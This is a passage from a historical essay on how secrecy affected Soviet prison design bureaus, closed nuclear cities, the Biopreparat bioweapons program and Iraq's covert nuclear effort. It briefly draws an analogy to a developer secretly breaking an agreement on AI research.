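Prisoners ate far better than they had in the camps, and success could set them free. Shevyrin cites an NKVD report that 156 specialists were released. David Galperin, an explosives chemist, got his freedom, a clean record and a medal on the same day in August 1943. Less prominent prisoners could expect smaller rewards. E. I. Briskin, a former chief engineer of an engine plant, worked on aircraft engines in a prison bureau during the war but served his full ten years, and the government then exiled him to Kazakhstan. Prisoners who failed or displeased the officers could be sent back to a camp.

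### TsKB-29 and its bombers

The most famous bureau, TsKB-29 in Moscow, designed aircraft. Its leading prisoner was Andrei Tupolev, the country's foremost aircraft designer. Vintage Aviation News' *Today in Aviation History* dates his arrest to October 21, 1937. VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016) reports that he spent about a year in Butyrka prison before his transfer. The aviation writer C. V. Glines, reviewing a memoir by Tupolev's colleague Leonid Kerber, writes that Tupolev led 150 specialists. Stalin sent their specifications through Beria.

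The bureau produced two of the main Soviet bombers of the war, the Pe-2 and the Tu-2. Glines credits both to Tupolev's group, but MiGFlug's *Tupolev Tu-2* credits the Pe-2 to a separate team under Vladimir Petlyakov. The names support MiGFlug's account, because Soviet aircraft usually took the first letters of the chief designer's surname. Petlyakov's plane began as a high-altitude fighter that flew in December 1939, and his team made it a dive bomber the following year. Tupolev's Tu-2 first flew in January 1941, a little over two years after he arrived at the bureau. It is hard to tell whether prison slowed the work. The pace doesn't look slow, but no free team was designing the same bomber for comparison, and Tupolev had been building large aircraft since the 1920s.

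The engineers worked and slept in the same building, so they could keep discussing problems after work. In Kerber's account, the police and party members who watched them knew nothing about aviation. Such overseers could hardly decide which engineer needed which information, as a strict need-to-know rule would require. Tupolev also brought recent foreign knowledge into prison, because he had studied aircraft factories in Germany and the United States shortly before his arrest.

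### The rocket engineers at Kazan

The bureau at an aircraft engine plant in Kazan was smaller. Nuriev estimates from prisoners' memoirs that 25 to 35 imprisoned specialists worked there over the years, alongside 20 to 25 free employees. Most of them improved piston engines. The engineer Valentin Glushko came in 1940 to develop liquid-fuel rocket engines that would give propeller planes a short burst of extra thrust at takeoff or in combat.

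In January 1943 Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, took charge of fitting a rocket booster to a Pe-2. The plant started assembling the parts in February, and the plane was flying with its rocket that summer, about three years after Glushko's arrival but only about half a year after Korolev's group began. The engine was still unreliable. An accident during ground tests in August 1944 exposed a weak electrical ignition system, so the engineers switched to a fuel that ignited by itself, but the rocket unit still exploded in flight more than once. Glushko and Korolev were released in the summer of 1944, before these problems were solved.

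According to Nuriev, free employees, who served as junior technicians and support staff, signed a promise to talk with the prisoners only about work. They could not discuss politics or a prisoner's past, or ask for a surname. The rules hid the prisoners' identities without stopping people from talking about the engines.

The engineers lacked information from abroad. Ministry reports praised the rocket installation as the first of its kind, achieved without any outside experience. *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)* (Harrison, 2000) shows that Germany already had a more powerful rocket fighter by then. But free Soviet engineers could not read German military secrets either, so imprisonment does not explain why the prisoners lacked this information.

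Free engineers also had trouble with rockets. According to Harrison's *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (2004), their rocket fighter, the BI, flew in 1942, but the project ended in catastrophe early the next year. A fighter that depends on its rocket is much harder to build than a booster for an existing plane, so the two projects don't show whether prisoners or free engineers worked better.

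### Marfino

Marfino, on the northern edge of Moscow, opened in the late 1940s to develop telephones whose calls eavesdroppers could not understand. Several hundred prisoners and free employees worked there. It is famous because of two of the prisoners, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn and the literary scholar Lev Kopelev. Solzhenitsyn set his novel *In the First Circle* there and modeled one of the main characters on Kopelev, who later wrote a memoir.

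The engineers built devices that scrambled speech at one end of a line and restored it at the other. Solzhenitsyn tested how many syllables a listener could make out after speech had passed through each device. Kopelev translated foreign technical literature for his colleagues. The work needed linguists, mathematicians and radio engineers, and at Marfino they could work together.

One case at Marfino came closer to real compartmentalization. The police recorded a man telephoning the American embassy to betray a Soviet spy, and they asked Kopelev to identify the voice. Kopelev had to promise not to tell the other prisoners, but he told Solzhenitsyn, who put the case in the novel.

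The novel is less useful for judging how fast the work went, since Solzhenitsyn was free to invent, but it shows one way fear could slow a project. Three officials knowingly give the minister false reports about the secure telephone because he wants it by a date they cannot meet. A manager who hears only good news can't move people to the problem holding everyone up. This would happen even if every engineer could read every document. Solzhenitsyn did not see the work finished, because the authorities sent him to a camp in Kazakhstan in 1950.

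### Separating prison from secrecy

At least four things affected research in the prison bureaus, and only one of them, the police's restrictions on the engineers' contacts, resembles compartmentalization. The police also coerced the engineers and gathered them in one place, and the arrests had already done damage before any bureau opened.

Coercion changed what people worked on as well as how hard they worked. Harrison points out that the imprisoned rocket engineers had to design boosters and other aids for existing planes when they would have preferred to follow their own ideas. Some of this redirection would have happened without coercion. Arkhip Lyulka, a free engineer, spent years looking for money to build a jet engine before he got proper funding at the end of 1939. Within days of the German invasion in 1941, the government shelved his project in favor of the BI rocket fighter.

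Free engineers also worked under threat. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) models the fear of imprisonment as a way for Stalin's state to discipline workers outside the camps. Comparing prison bureaus with free ones therefore means comparing strong coercion with weaker coercion, and the wider Soviet secrecy rules applied to both.

Prisoners who were released but kept the same job would make a better comparison. Kerber was one, and the Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich* records that he left custody in May 1941 and stayed at TsKB-29 as a civilian employee. But Germany invaded the following month, so any change in his work after that could have had many causes.

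Gathering experts in one place probably helped. The NKVD could order a specialist from a distant camp to join a project, while a free institute had to compete for people. In 1942 the director of the main free rocket institute complained that one of his departments had 10 engineers for 26 research topics. The NKVD could also send prisoners where they were needed. It lent Lapshin and another prisoner to a shipyard that was converting worn-out aircraft engines for ships. The other man designed a coupling, Lapshin worked out how to manufacture its parts, and the shipyard put it into production. The loan did the opposite of compartmentalization by bringing knowledge from one industry to another that lacked it.

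The arrests did damage that doesn't appear in any bureau's records. In 1937, the police arrested two men at the country's main rocket institute, the director and the designer of the Katyusha rocket launcher, and both died. Korolev's rocket plane was ready for flight tests when the government stopped work on it in June 1938, a few days before his arrest. According to HistoryNet, interrogators broke his jaw, and he mined gold in Siberia for 12 hours a day and lost all his teeth to scurvy. Soviet rocketry went without his work for more than a year before anyone put him in a bureau.

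Sometimes a prison bureau got credit for finishing work that an arrest had interrupted. A. D. Charomsky had designed a promising diesel engine for aircraft, but the production engines had defects. The factory blamed the design, and the research institute blamed the factory. The police arrested Charomsky and several of his assistants, and the NKVD then appointed him chief designer of a prison bureau to finish the engine. His team built and tested two diesels between 1939 and 1941, but he might well have finished them sooner if the police had not arrested him.

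At an artillery plant in Perm, restricted contacts left two design teams working on the same problem without sharing their designs. The plant already had a free design bureau when the NKVD brought in a prison bureau that had fled Leningrad in 1942. According to Shevyrin, the free bureau's chief, S. P. Gurenko, asked to develop guns jointly and spent three hours trying to persuade the prison bureau's deputy head, an NKVD man named Samarsky, who flatly refused. When the leading imprisoned designer, Mikhail Tsirulnikov, took Gurenko's side, Samarsky sent him out of the room.

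Both bureaus designed a 45-millimeter antitank gun, and in tests the prisoners' gun grouped its shots more tightly. The prisoners did better despite the separation between the bureaus, and Shevyrin thinks the competition was healthy. Joint work might have produced a better gun, or it might have led both teams to settle early on the same design. The free bureau was also a weak competitor. Thirteen of its designers had complained that it had not put a new gun into mass production since 1940. The police had arrested many experienced artillery engineers, and the special prison at the plant held 150 people, so the arrests may have strengthened the prison bureau at the free bureau's expense.

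### Were the bureaus productive?

Historians disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Nuriev and Shevyrin ask what the prisoners contributed to the war, and conclude that it was a great deal. Besides the guns and engines, Shevyrin credits a small group of imprisoned chemists in Perm with finding a substitute for a scarce ingredient in the Katyusha's propellant. The group also developed a continuous process that let the plant make rocket charges twice as fast. Kerber's memoir likewise describes brilliant engineers who designed excellent aircraft despite their jailers. He knew the work firsthand, but he later became Tupolev's deputy and had good reason to admire what his friends had done.

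Asif Siddiqi, a historian of Soviet spaceflight, treats the bureaus as part of the state's long and difficult relationship with its specialists. According to the summary of his work in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016), officials believed that forced labor cost them almost nothing, which even led the police to arrest people whose skills they wanted, such as geologists for the mines. On this view, a fair account of the bureaus has to subtract what the same people would have achieved in freedom, which was probably a lot for men like Korolev and Tupolev.

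But the police did not arrest people mainly to staff their projects. *The Scale, Structure and Trends of Development* argues that political aims took absolute priority during the Terror. The state executed almost 700,000 people between August 1937 and November 1938, including many skilled specialists whom the NKVD's projects badly needed. A police force that cared most about research output would have kept those specialists alive. Siddiqi may still be right that the police picked out some professions because they were useful.

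Even the total damage is hard to measure, as Harrison's work on rocketry shows. He concludes that the Soviet Union would have lagged much less behind Germany in rocket aircraft if its designers had not faced so many obstacles, including arrests. But he declines to say how much of the lag came from coercion, cautious policy or poverty. By his figures, the Soviet Union spent at most about $10 million on jet and rocket propulsion for aircraft in the 1930s and 1940s, while Germany spent some $2 billion on the V-2 missile alone. Given that gap, even a completely open Soviet program would probably have fallen behind.

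The effect of restricted information is even harder to isolate. Suppose a prison bureau does as well as a free one. If gathering the experts raised its output by 50% and coercion cut it by 10%, then restricted information must have cut it by about 26%, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is roughly 1. If gathering the experts raised output by only 11% and coercion still cut it by 10%, restricted information had no effect. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for any of the bureaus. In most of them, prisoners could discuss the work with their own team.

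## Soviet closed cities and the cost of the secrecy regime

A closed city was a Soviet settlement that outsiders could enter only with official permission, usually because people there did secret research or made weapons. The government built dozens of them in the two decades after the Second World War and left many off public maps. Most of their scientists were free and well paid, so coercion explains less about how they worked than it does for scientists in the prison design bureaus. But the restrictions on closed cities isolated them from scientists elsewhere, and they also had to follow the Soviet state's strict secrecy rules.

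### How Arzamas-16 worked

Scientists at Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, designed the first Soviet atomic bomb. In 1946 it was a town of about 3,000 people, with a disused monastery and a small armaments factory. Secret police ringed it with barbed wire before the laboratory's scientific director, Yuli Khariton, arrived that April, according to Higgins's interview with him, *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*. *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017), by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, explains that officials first called the site Arzamas-60, but changed the number because it was the town's distance in kilometers from the city of Arzamas and might have given away its location.

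By 1948 the authorities had cut the town off completely. Residents of closed cities in general had to keep where they lived secret, and anyone moving in needed clearance from the security police. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* lists the accepted reasons for a trip out, such as the death of a close relative or urgent medical treatment. Travelers had to prove the need, submit their route and promise secrecy, and they left with a cover story to tell people outside. Officials relaxed the rules in 1954, and from 1957 residents could get long-term passes that at first let them out once a week. Anyone who came back late could lose the pass for three months.

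These rules would have kept most staff from attending a seminar in Moscow while they were building their first bombs. The rules probably restricted senior scientists less, since Khariton had a personal railway carriage for the trip. Scientists also could not publish their weapons work, and censors checked almost everything printed in the Soviet Union.

In return, the staff lived far better than most Soviet citizens. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Arzamas-16, recalled very large salaries and a good supply of food and goods. These benefits probably spared the Soviet program some of the recruiting trouble that secrecy caused American laboratories. At Chelyabinsk-65, a closed city that made plutonium, residents voted in 1989 and 1999 to keep the fence, and half of the nuclear scientists said they would not stay if the city opened.

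Residents nicknamed their town "Los Arzamas", but they probably could not talk as freely as the scientists at Los Alamos. The authorities did not trust typists, so scientists wrote their reports by hand and used code words, such as "zero points" for neutrons. Informers were common. When the physicist Andrei Sakharov visited in 1949, his colleague Yakov Zeldovich warned him that the less he knew about matters that didn't concern him, the better off he would be. Zeldovich said that Khariton had "taken on the burden of knowing it all".

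This sounds like a need-to-know rule with one well-informed person at the center, as in the Manhattan Project under Groves. Khariton was better placed than Groves to make it work, because he was a physicist and could recognize when one group needed another's result. Zeldovich's warning covered only matters outside Sakharov's own work, so people may still have talked openly within a group. But one remark and a few office rules are too little evidence to judge how often missing information delayed anyone's work.

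Even Khariton never found out whether the government had other scientists hidden away to replace him and his colleagues if they failed. He told Higgins that they had assumed it did. The government later built a second weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, in the Urals, both as a spare in case an enemy destroyed Arzamas-16 and to compete with it. Some of the duplicated work in the Soviet program was therefore intentional.

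### Using the stolen American design

Detailed sketches of the American plutonium bomb began to reach Khariton in Moscow shortly before the first American test in July 1945. They came mainly from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos. Only a small group of Soviet physicists were allowed to read such material. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, used it to choose his colleagues' problems without telling them where the ideas came from. Khariton knew that the sketches were stolen but not by whom, and he first heard of Fuchs when the British arrested him in 1950.

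The physicists with access to the sketches of the American bomb were already working on their own design, so they argued about what to do with the sketches. After Hiroshima, Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible, and the leaders decided to build the American one first because they knew it worked. Peter Kapitsa, perhaps the most eminent Soviet physicist, objected in a letter to Stalin that November. He thought the American method was slow and expensive and that Soviet scientists should find their own. Kapitsa also criticized Lavrenty Beria, the police chief who ran the project, and later lost the directorship of his institute. The project therefore lost a critic because of Stalin's politics, not because of compartmentalization.

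Khariton estimated that the intelligence brought the first Soviet test, of a bomb copied from a stolen design, forward by two or three years, to August 1949. As a rough check, the Soviet scientists tested their own design two years later, in 1951. Khariton said it was much smaller than the copy and twice as powerful. They might have needed longer without the stolen design, because they learned from building the copy, but copying also took time they could have spent on their own bomb.

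The supply of plutonium also limits how much time the sketches could have saved. Khariton suggested that the Soviet Union had too little plutonium to have any bombs between the 1949 and 1951 tests. If the 1949 test had to wait for plutonium, finishing the design sooner would have brought the test forward by less than the time saved on design.

Checking the intelligence took up part of the effort it saved. The physicists had sketches but not all the calculations behind them, and they worried that the Americans had planted false information, so they redid all the American calculations. During the war, Kurchatov also needed a working laboratory to check what Fuchs sent, and a housing shortage in Moscow made it hard to bring in staff. The stolen design saved them from pursuing approaches that would have failed, but they still had to understand the bomb well enough to have designed it.

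Hiding the source may have made the checking more reliable. A physicist who doesn't know the American answer cannot adjust a calculation to agree with it, so a match is good evidence that both are right. In the Iraq case described earlier, CIA analysts had no such independent test and were misled when the rules hid the source from them. The secrecy probably also led some of Kurchatov's colleagues to spend weeks on questions the reports had already answered.

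The checking was most important for the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. Khariton said that the stolen American ideas for it were all wrong and that Soviet scientists developed their own independently. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, also told an interviewer that the popular belief that Fuchs gave the Soviets useful hydrogen bomb secrets was nonsense, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

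Soviet physicists and spies have competed for credit for the first Soviet bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence, rather than the physicists, was responsible for it. Khariton's estimate that espionage saved two or three years is more believable because he was a physicist giving the spies so much credit. Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior Russian intelligence official, made a similar concession when he insisted that physicists did most of the work, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*. But he was also denying that a leading Western scientist had been a source, so he had a reason to play down the spies' role.

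### Harrison's estimates of the secrecy tax

Most measurements of the cost of Soviet secrecy come from the economic historian Mark Harrison. His book *Secret Leviathan* describes a state in which need-to-know applied to all officials and ministries kept secrets from one another as strictly as from the public. In 1948, the Finance Ministry was preparing a budget that covered the upkeep of prisoners and guards in the labor camps. It asked the Interior Ministry, which ran the camps, to confirm how many there were. The Interior Ministry refused because too many finance officials would see the figures.

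Every Soviet office, factory and institute had a secret department that tracked each classified document from its creation until someone burned or archived it. Harrison compares this work to a tax on every transfer of a document. The logs and inventories were also secret, so officials had to log and inventory those too.

*Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison, 2013) measures this burden using the archive of the KGB, the Soviet security police, in Soviet Lithuania. The archive's digital catalog describes every file. Harrison sorted 1,003 management files from 1954 to 1982 by keyword and found that 34% existed to keep track of secret paperwork. No other activity accounted for more than 20%. In 1973 the Lithuanian KGB sent or received 1.3 million secret items, or about 1,000 for each employee.

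For comparison, Harrison calculated that the US departments responsible for most classification spent $5.7 billion on protecting secret information in 2010, equal to about 3.1% of the $184.6 billion spent on personnel and related activities. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Soviet one is a share of surviving files, the US one is a ratio of spending, and they are decades apart. The roughly tenfold difference between them is therefore not a reliable measure of how much heavier the Soviet burden was.

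Harrison cautions that the 34% may be too high for most Soviet organizations, because the KGB probably handled more secrets than they did. He also assumed that a file on tracking documents took as much work as any other file, and he admits that he has no idea whether this is true. The figure could instead be too low, because clerks seem to have burned many of the logs. After 1982 the share rises to 71%, but mainly because an unusual number of logs from 1984 and 1985 survived.

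The figure is also a poor guide to secrecy's effect on research, because people who design bombs do much besides paperwork. If an engineer spent 15% of the week on paperwork, and a third of that went to tracking secrets, the engineer would lose 5% of the week. That loss is real but modest, and it would probably fall mostly on clerks and managers. This estimate also leaves out duplicated research, which could be a larger loss.

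In 1947, Stalin introduced long prison terms for officials who disclosed secrets by accident or neglect. *Costing secrecy* (Harrison, 2015) uses this change in the law to study the effect of fear. It explains that Stalin wanted to stop officials and researchers from sharing information and scientific findings with the country's former allies. But the location of every labor camp was also secret, and a camp commandant could not order food or use the camp's bank account without revealing that the camp existed.

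Frightened labor camp commandants wrote to their superiors, who formed working groups that debated solutions for years and adopted none. The instructions on handling secret documents were top secret, so officials with only the lower clearance could not read the rules they had to follow. Business slowed but did not stop, because people found ways around the law and gradually got used to the risk. Harrison thinks officials lost many thousands of hours, though he has no total. A laboratory ordering equipment would have faced a similar problem, but a weapons laboratory that Beria protected could probably solve it faster than a labor camp could.

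Secrecy also gave people inside weapons programs a way to avoid scrutiny. Harrison (2017) reports in *Secrecy and State Capacity* that Soviet weapons designers in the 1930s kept their projects secret from potential buyers and competitors. Factory managers likewise withheld their production costs from the defense ministry, which was supposed to pay them cost plus a fixed margin. This kind of compartmentalization does nothing to stop foreign spies, and it can hide a bad project from the people who should cancel it.

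By the 1980s, even Soviet leaders did not know what they spent on defense. The official figure for 1980 was 17.1 billion rubles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 48.7 billion, and the CIA 94 billion. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided in 1986 to publish the real figure, officials added up the spending and got a total too small for anyone to believe. The prices the armed forces paid for weapons left out many hidden subsidies, and nobody could quickly find them all. In 1989 Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion rubles, which Western experts still thought was too low.

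Secrecy was only part of the reason the Soviet government didn't know what its weapons cost. Planners also set prices that often had little to do with costs. Without knowing the real costs, the government could not sensibly decide whether to spend more on rockets or on computers. A bad decision could put researchers on the wrong project even if they had full access to their colleagues' notebooks.

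The KGB's vetting may have deprived the country of some talent. In 1972, its officers in the Lithuanian town of Panevėžys listed 79 people who held senior positions despite compromising evidence against them. Only three of the 128 pieces of evidence concerned their own recent actions. Most concerned relatives or events decades earlier. Such evidence is a poor guide to loyalty and has nothing to do with ability. Harrison suspects that the system turned away capable people, but notes that some who failed the vetting kept their jobs because replacements were scarce.

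In Harrison's view, Soviet leaders accepted a less capable state in return for a firmer hold on power, so he does not conclude that their secrecy was irrational. He also argues that a small amount of secrecy makes a state more capable, and that the harm outweighs the benefit only beyond that point. Åslund (2023), reviewing *Secret Leviathan*, disputes this, pointing out that the Nordic countries have practiced extreme openness since the 18th century and have some of the most capable governments in the world.

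### What the science cities study measures

Some evidence suggests that Soviet research towns were good for innovation in the long run. In *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies*, Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2020) studied "science cities", 95 middle-sized towns in Russia where the Soviet government concentrated research laboratories. Only about a fifth of the places with a science city in their data were closed, and some closed cities had a military base and no research.

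The government often put science cities in places that already had factories and people, so comparing them with average Russian towns would be misleading. Schweiger and her colleagues instead paired each science city with the most similar town that did not become one. They compared the towns' location, climate, distance from railroads, number of factories and universities shortly after the war, and population at several dates back to 1897. They found matches for 79 places with science cities among 61 other towns, some of which they used more than once.

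Decades later, the science cities were still ahead of the matched towns. The share of residents with a graduate education was 4 to 5 percentage points higher, and each science city produced about 8 to 9 more applications for European patents between 2006 and 2015. Applications that also had inventors elsewhere counted only partially toward a town's total.

Some of the difference comes from recent government support. Russia resumed funding for 14 of the cities in the 2000s, and excluding them reduces the patent advantage by about 65%, to roughly three per city. The education advantage hardly changes. In a summary of the published study for CEPR, an economic research network, Schweiger and her colleagues attribute the lasting effects to skilled people who stayed where the government had put them and became more productive by working near one another.

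This finding does not show that secrecy is harmless, because Schweiger and her colleagues matched closed science cities only with closed places that had no such laboratories. That design is right for measuring what concentrated research does for a town, but it removes the effect of closing the town. Five closed science cities had no suitable match and dropped out of the comparison.

Comparing closed science cities with open ones would better measure how much secrecy hindered research, but still only roughly. The government closed cities because of the work they did, and designing warheads differs from basic research in many ways besides secrecy. Patents are also a poor measure of a closed city's output, because its scientists cannot patent a secret weapon. And patents filed after 2006 are weak evidence of whether the staff would have built a better bomb in 1950 if they had been able to talk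 more freely.

Restricting access to the closed cities may have done more harm after the Cold War. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that leaders of Russia's nuclear cities had trouble persuading the security services that the cities had anything besides military assets. Outsiders had never seen large parts of Snezhinsk, while visitors could enter almost any district of Obninsk, another nuclear research city, so a scientist looking for civilian customers would have had an easier time there.

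### Why some fields kept up

Secrecy was probably not the main thing holding Soviet research back, since nuclear weapons and rockets were among both its most secret fields and its most successful. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States and launched the first satellite in 1957. Nuclear physics and aerospace are still among Russia's technological strengths. Computing was less secret as a whole, but it fell far behind. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to base their main family of computers on IBM's System/360, which had already been on the market for several years.

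The difference in priority probably explains more than the difference in secrecy. Around two-thirds of Soviet research spending was military. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes how the bomb became the top national priority after Hiroshima, with hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and factories working on it. The Soviet Union also had strong nuclear physicists before the war. As in the Manhattan Project, support on this scale could have made up for time lost to secrecy.

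Copying also works better for bombs than for computers. A bomb design that worked in 1945 still worked in 1949, and one successful test was enough to change how other governments behaved. A copied computer is out of date if the original manufacturer has since released two better ones. The Soviet Union also needed large numbers of reliable electronic parts, which its factories struggled to make, and Western governments restricted exports of advanced computers. These problems would have held Soviet computing back even if engineers there had shared everything with one another.

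Secrecy may still have done particular harm to computing. Bomb designers needed to satisfy only a few customers, all inside the secrecy regime, but computers improve when many people use them, find faults and write programs. Harrison notes that the Soviet state kept early digital technology from anyone it did not completely trust.

The state held back two other information technologies more openly. In the early 1950s, the engineer Vladimir Fridkin designed a photocopier at the Institute of Crystallography, and his colleagues used it to copy articles from foreign journals. When the KGB found out, it had the machine dismantled and its development stopped. The government also delayed long-distance dialing, which would have let people make more calls than the KGB could listen to. In 1970 the average Soviet citizen made fewer than two long-distance calls, compared with 35 in the United States.

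In both cases, the state blocked a technology because people could use it to share information. Fridkin had already built a working copier, so more open discussion among the engineers would not have saved it.

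## Weapons programs hidden from inspectors

Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 had to keep their results from rivals, but no treaty banned their work. A developer that secretly violated an agreement on AI research would have to hide the work itself, as at least two large weapons programs did. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons program after signing a treaty in 1972 that banned such weapons. Iraq worked toward a nuclear bomb in the 1980s although it had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both programs achieved less than their leaders wanted and stayed hidden for about ten years or more.

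### What people in Biopreparat knew

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so nobody had a right to visit Soviet laboratories. The Soviet Union still had to mislead foreign governments and their spies. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to build a new biological program between 1969 and 1971, before the Soviet Union signed the convention. A top secret edict in 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization, which managed much of the work. A second edict, in 1974, launched a program to use biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which would have given civilian institutes a plausible reason to hire biologists and buy equipment.

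The military's records are still secret, and its officers have only denied that the program was offensive. The main history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012), therefore relies heavily on interviews with people from the civilian side. They could describe Biopreparat well, but they knew much less about the military institutes or the decisions made above them.

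Zilinskas writes that the biological program was classified even higher than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Access required a special "F" clearance, which very few officials and officers received at first.

The Soviet state told people different things depending on their position. Outsiders were told Biopreparat was a civilian biotechnology organization. Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB told them the United States was developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to as well. In fact, President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions, and none of the scientists interviewed for the history had official knowledge of how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must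 have known the Americans had stopped, but did not necessarily tell the officials and soldiers below them.

The false briefings may have helped the work, since a cover story can motivate people who believe it, just as the truth motivated Feynman's computing group. Some of the Soviet scientists didn't believe the briefings and thought they were a crude appeal to patriotism.

But the false claims also made it harder to question the program's value. In the late 1960s, a faction in the defense ministry considered the biological program ineffective, and unnecessary given the growing nuclear arsenal. Zilinskas suggests that supporters responded by citing intelligence that the Americans had secretly moved their program into universities and companies. Officials who could not see the raw reports would have had trouble disputing this. Leitenberg and his colleagues judge that the research cost billions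 of rubles and added nothing to the country's security. If they are right, secrecy may have done more harm by prolonging the program than by slowing it down.

Despite the compartments, Biopreparat's scientists also learned about the military's plans from military colleagues while working or relaxing together, much as the CIA's analysts used personal contacts to get around codeword compartments. People could pick up news this way, but it was a poor substitute for regular exchange between institutes.

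### Hands-on skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, gives the most developed argument that hiding a program weakens its science. For *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she interviewed veterans of the American and Soviet bioweapons programs and did two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had some of its facilities. She also studied the smaller programs of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve agent in 1995.

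Her argument starts from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people do not write down. Laboratory workers adjust a written procedure until it works for them, and they rarely record the adjustments. A newcomer can pick up some of this skill by watching an expert. Learning the rest takes long collaboration, because the expert can't put it into words. A program therefore needs stable teams whose members work closely together and visit other teams.

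Leaders who fear exposure of a weapons program tend to choose staff for loyalty over ability. They organize the work to avoid notice, even if that separates people who should work together, and they may have to move it when someone gets suspicious. Aum Shinrikyo lost some of its skill when it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

Programs can also lose skill without hiding from anyone. The American and Soviet programs both had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between facilities. In the early 2000s, the United States struggled to resume making a foam material for its Trident missile warheads because specialists had retired. Hiding slows a program in this way only if it causes more moves and departures, or fewer visits, than the program would otherwise have had.

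*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) contains four scholars' reviews of the book and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's response. She seeks to explain why the Soviet program, which began 20 years before the American one, had achieved only about as much by the 1960s, and why it expanded enormously in its last 20 years but failed to produce any weapon based on genetically engineered agents. She blames a combination of political intrusion, fragmented projects and teams, secrecy, bad management and economic shortages. Some facilities were innovative, but fragmentation kept their advances from spreading to the others.

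The Soviet Union's loss of its head start is weak evidence about the effects of hiding from treaty partners, because it happened before the convention existed. The Soviet program was already secret then, but so was the American one. Stalin's damage to Soviet biology is a better explanation. The police arrested many microbiologists in the 1930s and put some to work in prison laboratories. Stalin later backed Trofim Lysenko, whose rise drove many competent scientists out of the field.

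The second fact fits her argument better, but the goal had also changed. Genetic engineering was new everywhere in the 1970s, and Soviet biologists were behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to persuade the leadership, apparently promoted weapons partly because he could not get money for biology any other way. Even a fully open Soviet program might have failed to catch up and finish such weapons in 20 years.

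Ben Ouagrham-Gormley acknowledges that the program still developed and tested several weapons based on older agents and made scientific discoveries useful in civilian medicine. One of the reviewers, Alexander Montgomery, wrote that her long list of the program's problems made him wonder how it had produced anything useful. Another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, suggested that fragmentation might have helped, because scientists in a huge, divided program could avoid Moscow's interference. She replied that the KGB and the Communist Party had people in every facility, and credited the program's successes to a few directors and politicians who worked around the system.

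Hymans also complained that the book does not say clearly what counts as success. He notes that the anthrax that leaked from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing toward the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that this was an accident with an unfinished product, and that a weapon also needs a working means of delivery. Her definition is reasonable for judging whether the program met its goals, but outsiders also care about the danger, and a covert project can become dangerous long before it meets its goals.

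### Iraq after 1981

Iraq signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later bought a research reactor, known as Osirak, from France. Saddam Hussein hoped to use it for weapons, but French technicians worked at the site and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited it. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on June 7, 1981, before it began operating.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues that the 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. She interviewed Iraqi nuclear scientists and describes Iraq's earlier pursuit of the bomb as "directionless and disorganized" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarizing her article, says that secrecy slowed the program but that Iraq also became far more committed to it. Comparing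 Iraq before and after 1981 would therefore make secrecy look harmless or even helpful, even though Saddam's new determination probably caused the progress.

After losing the reactor, Iraq changed its method, and by the mid-1980s it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, according to Arms Control Wonk (2005). Braut-Hegghammer calls the new route harder and slower, but the old one may not have led to a bomb. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how long the reactor would have needed to make enough plutonium for one weapon. An IAEA official estimated about four years and the US Congressional Research Service 10 to 30, while Israel's estimate was much shorter. The two longer estimates assume that Iraq evaded all inspections. Reiter thinks the French technicians would have noticed and France would then have stopped supplying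 fuel. If he is right, the secret program gave Iraq a slow route to the bomb in place of one that was probably closed.

The program also lost foreign help. By one estimate, hundreds of foreign technicians had worked at the reactor, but a secret weapons program could not safely employ people who might report it. An August 1981 State Department assessment, quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), concluded that the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily by limiting its access to material and technical assistance. The war with Iran also helped end Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms.

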